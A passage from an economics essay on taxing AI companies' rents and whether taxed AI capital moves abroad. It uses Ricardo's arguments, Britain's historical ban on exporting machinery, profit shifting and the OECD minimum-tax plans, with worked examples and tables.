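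The same difficulty is greater for leading AI models because so many attempts to build one fail. The start-up that turned £100 into £210 in the earlier example seemed to earn a large rent, but investors in the two ventures together earned only the normal return. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish true rents, which investors could expect in advance, from returns that look excessive only afterwards. Ricardo's landlord took no such risk to create the land, so taxing his rent could not reduce its supply.

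A monopoly over AI also raises prices, which land rent does not. Suppose a company's AI service costs £4 a unit to provide, and every £1 off the price sells ten more units. The company earns most by charging £12 and selling 80 units, which gives it £640 of rent. Competition would bring the price down to £4 and sales up to 160 units. Customers would gain the £640 and another £320 from the extra units. A tax on the rent can collect the £640, but it cannot recover the £320 because the company would still sell only 80 units.

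This is why Bastani and Waldenström prefer regulating data monopolies to taxing them. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which workers build the AI. In it, a monopolist restricts the use of AI, so fewer workers lose pay, but there is also less to share. When AI first spreads, the monopolist's profit is too small to cover the displaced workers' losses, so the state has to tax the people who build AI as well. Later, the profit alone is enough to cover those losses.

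If AI companies compete in the model, they earn no monopoly profit, and the engineers and researchers who build AI gain most. Their wages rise faster than output because other employers have to compete for them. The model fixes the number of such people, so their extra pay resembles the rent of good land, and taxing it doesn't reduce output. In reality, people can train for the work, and high pay attracts them to it.

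*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy (2026)* assumes that the owners of AI models earn lasting rents by charging a markup equal to a quarter of the value added in cognitive work. Without that markup, competition drives the net return on capital to zero, and taxes on robots and company profits raise little revenue. The quarter is an illustrative assumption, so the simulation is not evidence that AI companies will earn that much.

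History suggests that much of the gain from AI will go to people other than its developers. Trammell and Patel note that the developers of a new technology have usually kept only a small part of the profits it made possible. Most of the growth from railways, for example, went to people who traded goods over them. Ricardo's account of new machines supports the same conclusion. But Growiec and colleagues expect a few companies to dominate, because training is so expensive and finished models are so easy to run on more hardware.

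A government could create a more durable rent itself. Growiec and colleagues discuss a plan to cap the number of chips and robots that companies may build, auction permits to build them and share the proceeds among citizens. The permits would be scarce, like Ricardo's best land, but the government would create that scarcity by keeping companies from building machines that people could have used.

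Prediction 4, that taxes on rent neither slow accumulation nor raise prices, therefore holds well for land and partly for power and minerals, but should be applied cautiously to chip designs and models. When officials cannot separate rent from the normal return, they have to tax both at the same rate. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best common rate is higher when rents are larger and when fewer people own them. They assume that the consumption tax is limited, because an unlimited one would tax the rents anyway.

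An excess-profits tax like Senator Kelly's is meant to separate rents from the normal return by exempting profit up to some threshold. If the threshold is 5 per cent, a 50 per cent tax on the project returning £112 takes £3.50, the same as the cash-flow tax gains. But investors in a risky AI company may require 20 per cent. The excess-profits tax would take £7.50 of their £20 profit on £100 and might stop the project. Under a cash-flow tax, they would put in £50 and receive £60, which is still a 20 per cent return, and officials would not have to guess what return they needed. However, to treat AI companies that have not yet made a profit the same way, the state would have to pay them now in exchange for a share of receipts that may never come.

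## Whether taxed capital moves abroad

A government that has identified AI's profits or rents can tax them only if they stay within its reach. Ricardo ended his chapter on machinery by warning that capital might move abroad. His last two paragraphs contain one argument about capital and another about trade. Prediction 5, that a country loses capital if it is the only one taxing it, rests on the first.

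### Ricardo's two arguments

Owners put their capital where it brings the greatest net return, so if a state discourages machinery at home, they will move their capital abroad. Ricardo concluded that workers lose more when capital emigrates than when owners put it into machines, because machines at home still need people to build and run them, while capital sent abroad employs nobody at home.

The second step seems to conflict with Ricardo's chapter on foreign trade. He wrote that capital would quickly move from London to Yorkshire for a higher profit, but not necessarily from England to Holland. Owners worried about capital they could not supervise and disliked the thought of living under a strange government, so most accepted a lower profit at home. His theory of trade depended on this reluctance. He supposed that Portugal could make both wine and cloth with less labour than England, and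 admitted that if capital moved freely, English clothiers would do better to set up in Portugal.

The two chapters are consistent if owners are reluctant to leave but will do so for a large enough increase in return. Suppose they will give up to 2 percentage points of yearly return to stay. In the earlier calculations from Ricardo's figures, a capital of £20,000 earned 10 per cent without a machine, 11.5 per cent with a slightly better one and 55 per cent with a much better one. Owners would stay at home if only foreign countries allowed the slightly better machine, but they would leave for the much better one.

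A tax is limited in the same way as a ban. In the earlier example, the state could take £9,000 a year from the owner of the much better machine, enough to support all 300 displaced men. But if he could earn 55 per cent abroad untaxed, he would accept a tax of at most 2 per cent of his capital, or £400 a year, which would support sixteen men.

Mill disputed the third step. He thought a rich country with low profits saves so much that it can lose a moderate amount of capital without losing jobs. The outflow raises profits at home, people save more, and within a few months or years the country has as much capital as before. This is a good argument about a single outflow, but a permanent tax keeps the after-tax return at home below the return abroad, so new savings leave as well until capital at home is scarce enough to earn more before tax.

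Ricardo considered how trade would affect a country that refuses machinery while all others use it. Its goods cost more, so it buys from abroad and pays in money until its prices fall to the foreign level. He wrote that it might then exchange goods that took two days' labour for goods that took one. The country could reduce this loss by exporting goods for which machinery makes less difference, but it would still be poorer than if it had used machinery.

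A tax on AI would have a weaker effect of the same kind. In his chapter on wage taxes, Ricardo argued that a tax that raises the price of a few goods reduces their export, while one that raises all prices does not, because the exchange rate offsets the increase. AI matters much more to some industries than to others, so a tax on its use would harm the exports that rely on it most.

### Britain's ban on exporting machines

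Britain long tried to keep its best machines at home. An act of 1696 banned the export of machines for making silk stockings, later laws covered most textile machinery, and until 1824 skilled workers could not legally emigrate. If the policy had worked, British capital would have had less to gain by leaving. According to Hansard, an MP named Littleton warned in 1826 that if machines could be exported freely, "a great portion of our industry and capital would follow".

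Machines went abroad despite the restrictions on exporting them. Hansard's *exportation of machinery*, a debate of 1841, records that smugglers charged an average of 25 per cent of the value of a cotton mill's machinery to get it out of the country. One exporter shipped 500 cutters for finishing woollen cloth by declaring them as chaff cutters, a farm tool. The law also allowed the export of "tools", which included machines for making other machines. Emerson Tennent, the Member for Belfast, compared this to giving foreigners the tree and refusing them the fruit. He had visited a machine works in Hamburg that had an English director and English workmen, tools, iron and coal.

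*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) concludes from government records that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce. It also encouraged skilled people to leave. According to Hansard, petitioners reported that foreigners were hiring machine-makers in Manchester and had said they would stop if they could buy the machines instead.

In August 1843, Parliament took up a bill to end the ban on exporting machinery. In a speech recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons*, the minister who proposed it blamed the ban for the rise of machine-making in Belgium, whose machinery exports grew from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838. He admitted that 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. An opponent replied that Britain would be giving away the results of its manufacturers' ingenuity, and that officials could enforce the ban by making every machine-maker list what he built.

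The minister also calculated how much foreign manufacturers would save by buying British machines. Foreign machines cost 20 to 30 per cent more than British ones of the same quality, but transport and import duty would reduce the saving to 5 to 10 per cent. Machinery made up about 5 per cent of the value of the manufacturers' goods, so the goods would cost at most half of one per cent less.

By the same arithmetic, a 10 per cent tax on machines in Britain would have raised the price of cloth by about half of one per cent, which would have given a mill owner little reason to move. The minister had a motive for making the figure small, and a manufacturer with low profits might have cared about even that much. But the calculation shows that the incentive to move depends on how much of a business's costs the tax affects.

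### What ties AI capital to a place

An insurer that spends 5 per cent of its budget on AI is in the same position as the mill, but a cloud company is not, because chips are one of its largest costs. Suppose a chip costs £20,000, loses 30 per cent of its value in the first year, and draws 1.5 kilowatts all year, including cooling. An electricity tax of 1p per kilowatt-hour, close to what Representative Salinas proposes, would cost £131 a year, about 2 per cent of the £6,000 in value the chip loses in its first year. A 10 per cent tax on the purchase would cost £2,000. The electricity tax would seldom change where a company puts its chips, but the purchase tax might.

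Because chips lose value so fast, a company can move most of its capital abroad within five years by installing the replacements there. The site and its power connection stay behind. If sites with spare power are scarce everywhere, the company may stay and pay the tax out of the site's rent. American export controls also limit which countries can buy the most advanced chips, although Britain's experience with limits on machinery exports suggests that such controls are evaded and encourage other countries to make the restricted goods themselves.

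Being near customers matters less, because a signal can cross the Atlantic and return in under a tenth of a second, while an AI answer takes several seconds to produce. The claims office in the earlier example could therefore rent its AI from a data centre abroad. This weakens Ricardo's third step, since few people work in a data centre once it is running. It also means a tax on data centres at home would not protect the office's clerks.

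The Korean and American tax changes described earlier show that investment can respond strongly to tax, but they are poor evidence of how much investment would move abroad. The robots that Korean firms did not install may not have been installed anywhere else, and the American study compared places within one country, where Ricardo expected capital to move easily.

A company can move its reported profits abroad more easily than its chips. Suppose customers in a country with a 30 per cent profit tax pay an AI company £100 million a year, and serving them costs £20 million. The company assigns the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a country with a 5 per cent profit tax, and the subsidiary charges the local branch £75 million a year to use the model. The company now owes £1.5 million in the first country and £3.75 million in the second, instead of £24 million in the first. Tax officials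 can object that £75 million is more than an unrelated company would pay, but hardly anyone sells the rights to a leading model, so they have few prices to compare it with.

Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* cites estimates that companies shift about 40 per cent of global corporate profits offshore, which costs governments $100 billion to $240 billion a year. The 40 per cent claim is too broad, because estimates of about this size cover only the profits that multinationals make outside their home countries.

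Shifting profits abroad has a different effect from the emigration of capital that Ricardo feared. The machines and the jobs that depend on them stay, but the state loses money it could have used to compensate the workers the machines displaced.

### When foreigners own the machines

A country can also lose revenue because the AI it uses belongs to foreigners. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) uses a task model to estimate how automation would affect public budgets in the European Union, where governments take about 37 per cent of labour income and 20 per cent of capital income. In the benchmark case, machines take over another 5 per cent of all tasks in private firms and 2.5 per cent in public services such as health and education. Each newly automated task costs 20 per cent less at first. Output rises by 12 per cent, wages by 2.8 per cent and capital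 income by 23 per cent.

The budget deficit nevertheless grows by 0.87 per cent of value added (roughly, national output). About 4.5 per cent of value added shifts from labour to capital, where it is taxed at a rate 17.4 percentage points lower, so the state loses 0.79 per cent of value added. The rest of the increase comes mainly from the higher cost of public services, which rely heavily on labour. Tax revenue still rises, but more slowly than output.

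This result assumes that governments expand public services as fast as demand for them grows. If governments provide only as much as before, the deficit shrinks. Both results also assume that Europeans own all the capital. Bastani and colleagues then suppose that foreigners own everything automation adds.

| Change in the deficit, % of value added | Services grow with demand | Services stay the same |
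|---|---|---|
| Europeans own all capital | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Foreigners own the new capital, taxed where they live | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners own the new capital, taxed where firms use it | +0.8 | +0.2 |

Taxing the income where firms use the capital therefore brings the state between 2.1 and 2.7 per cent of value added. These figures do not test Ricardo's claim, because the model assumes that foreign owners accept whatever income is left after tax.

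Another of the study's simulations suggests that wages would fall by 9 to 10 per cent, instead of rising, if the capital stock could not grow. Machines would still take over tasks, but without new capital, output would not rise much. The yearly cost of using capital would rise from 15.8 per cent of its value to about 17 per cent. So if owners could always earn as much elsewhere, a tax that added only 7 or 8 per cent to the cost of using capital would keep out all the new investment. This is an extreme case, because owners who are reluctant to move their capital abroad, as Ricardo described, would tolerate some tax, and similar taxes abroad would leave them less to gain by moving.

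### Taxing across borders

More than 140 countries have worked on two tax plans through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. One plan, Pillar One, would tax part of the largest companies' profits where their customers are. The countries where a company sells would share the right to tax a quarter of its residual profit, which is the profit above 10 per cent of its revenue. If the AI company in the example were large enough to qualify and earned the same margin everywhere, £70 million of its £80 million profit would be residual. The customers' country could tax £17.5 million of that and collect £5.25 million, wherever the company keeps its model.

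Residual profit is only a rough measure of rent. A data-centre company with £500 million of capital and £100 million of revenue needs £25 million of profit to earn a 5 per cent return. The plan would treat £15 million of that as residual, although none of it is rent.

The other plan, Pillar Two, sets a minimum tax of 15 per cent for companies with revenue of at least €750 million. If the subsidiary in the example pays 5 per cent, another country may collect the missing 10 per cent. The company would then owe £12.75 million in all, and shifting its profits would still save it £11.25 million, down from £18.75 million. The minimum tax collects little from AI companies that have not yet made a profit.

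According to Windfall Trust, Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections, and Pillar Two is going ahead without applying to American multinationals. This leaves a large gap in taxing AI, since most of the leading AI companies are American. Other countries can still charge 15 per cent on the profits that subsidiaries of American companies report locally, but not on profits the companies have already moved elsewhere.

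Windfall Trust wants a future agreement to raise the minimum tax rate for the largest and most profitable companies above most national rates, perhaps to 25 per cent, and to allocate up to half of residual profits to the countries where their customers are. It concedes that companies might split themselves up to avoid the higher rate, and that the plan has little chance of being adopted in the near term.

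A common levy on AI chips or services would address both of Ricardo's arguments, because owners would gain nothing by moving and no country would have cheaper machines than another. But each country would gain by staying out. Belgium sold more machines because Britain would not export its own, and a country without the levy could attract data centres in the same way. A levy on chips might need fewer members than one on services, because only a few companies design the most advanced chips. If their home countries taxed every chip wherever it went, buyers could not avoid the tax by choosing another location. Most of the displaced workers, however, live outside the countries that would collect the money.

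### Which tax bases can leave

Prediction 5 holds to very different degrees for different taxes.

| Tax base | How an owner could escape | Does prediction 5 hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Land and existing power connections | No way to move them | No |
| Data-centre electricity | Build the next centre abroad | Only at high rates |
| AI chips and equipment | Install the next chips abroad | Yes, within a few years |
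| Reported company profit | Assign the model to a foreign subsidiary | Yes for revenue, less for jobs |
| Shares in AI companies | Found the next company abroad | Only for future companies |
| Profit taxed where customers are | Give up the customers | Hardly |
| Final use by households | Customers would have to leave | No |

Taxing customers avoids capital flight, but Ricardo's argument about trade can still apply. If Germany taxed all AI services used there, the AI company could not avoid the tax by moving its chips or its model abroad. But a German insurer that used AI to serve foreign customers would have higher costs than its foreign rivals and might lose business to them. A tax limited to final use, like the one Korinek and Lockwood recommend, avoids this problem because it exempts what the insurer buys for its business. That exemption also means the tax gives the insurer no incentive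 to keep its clerks.
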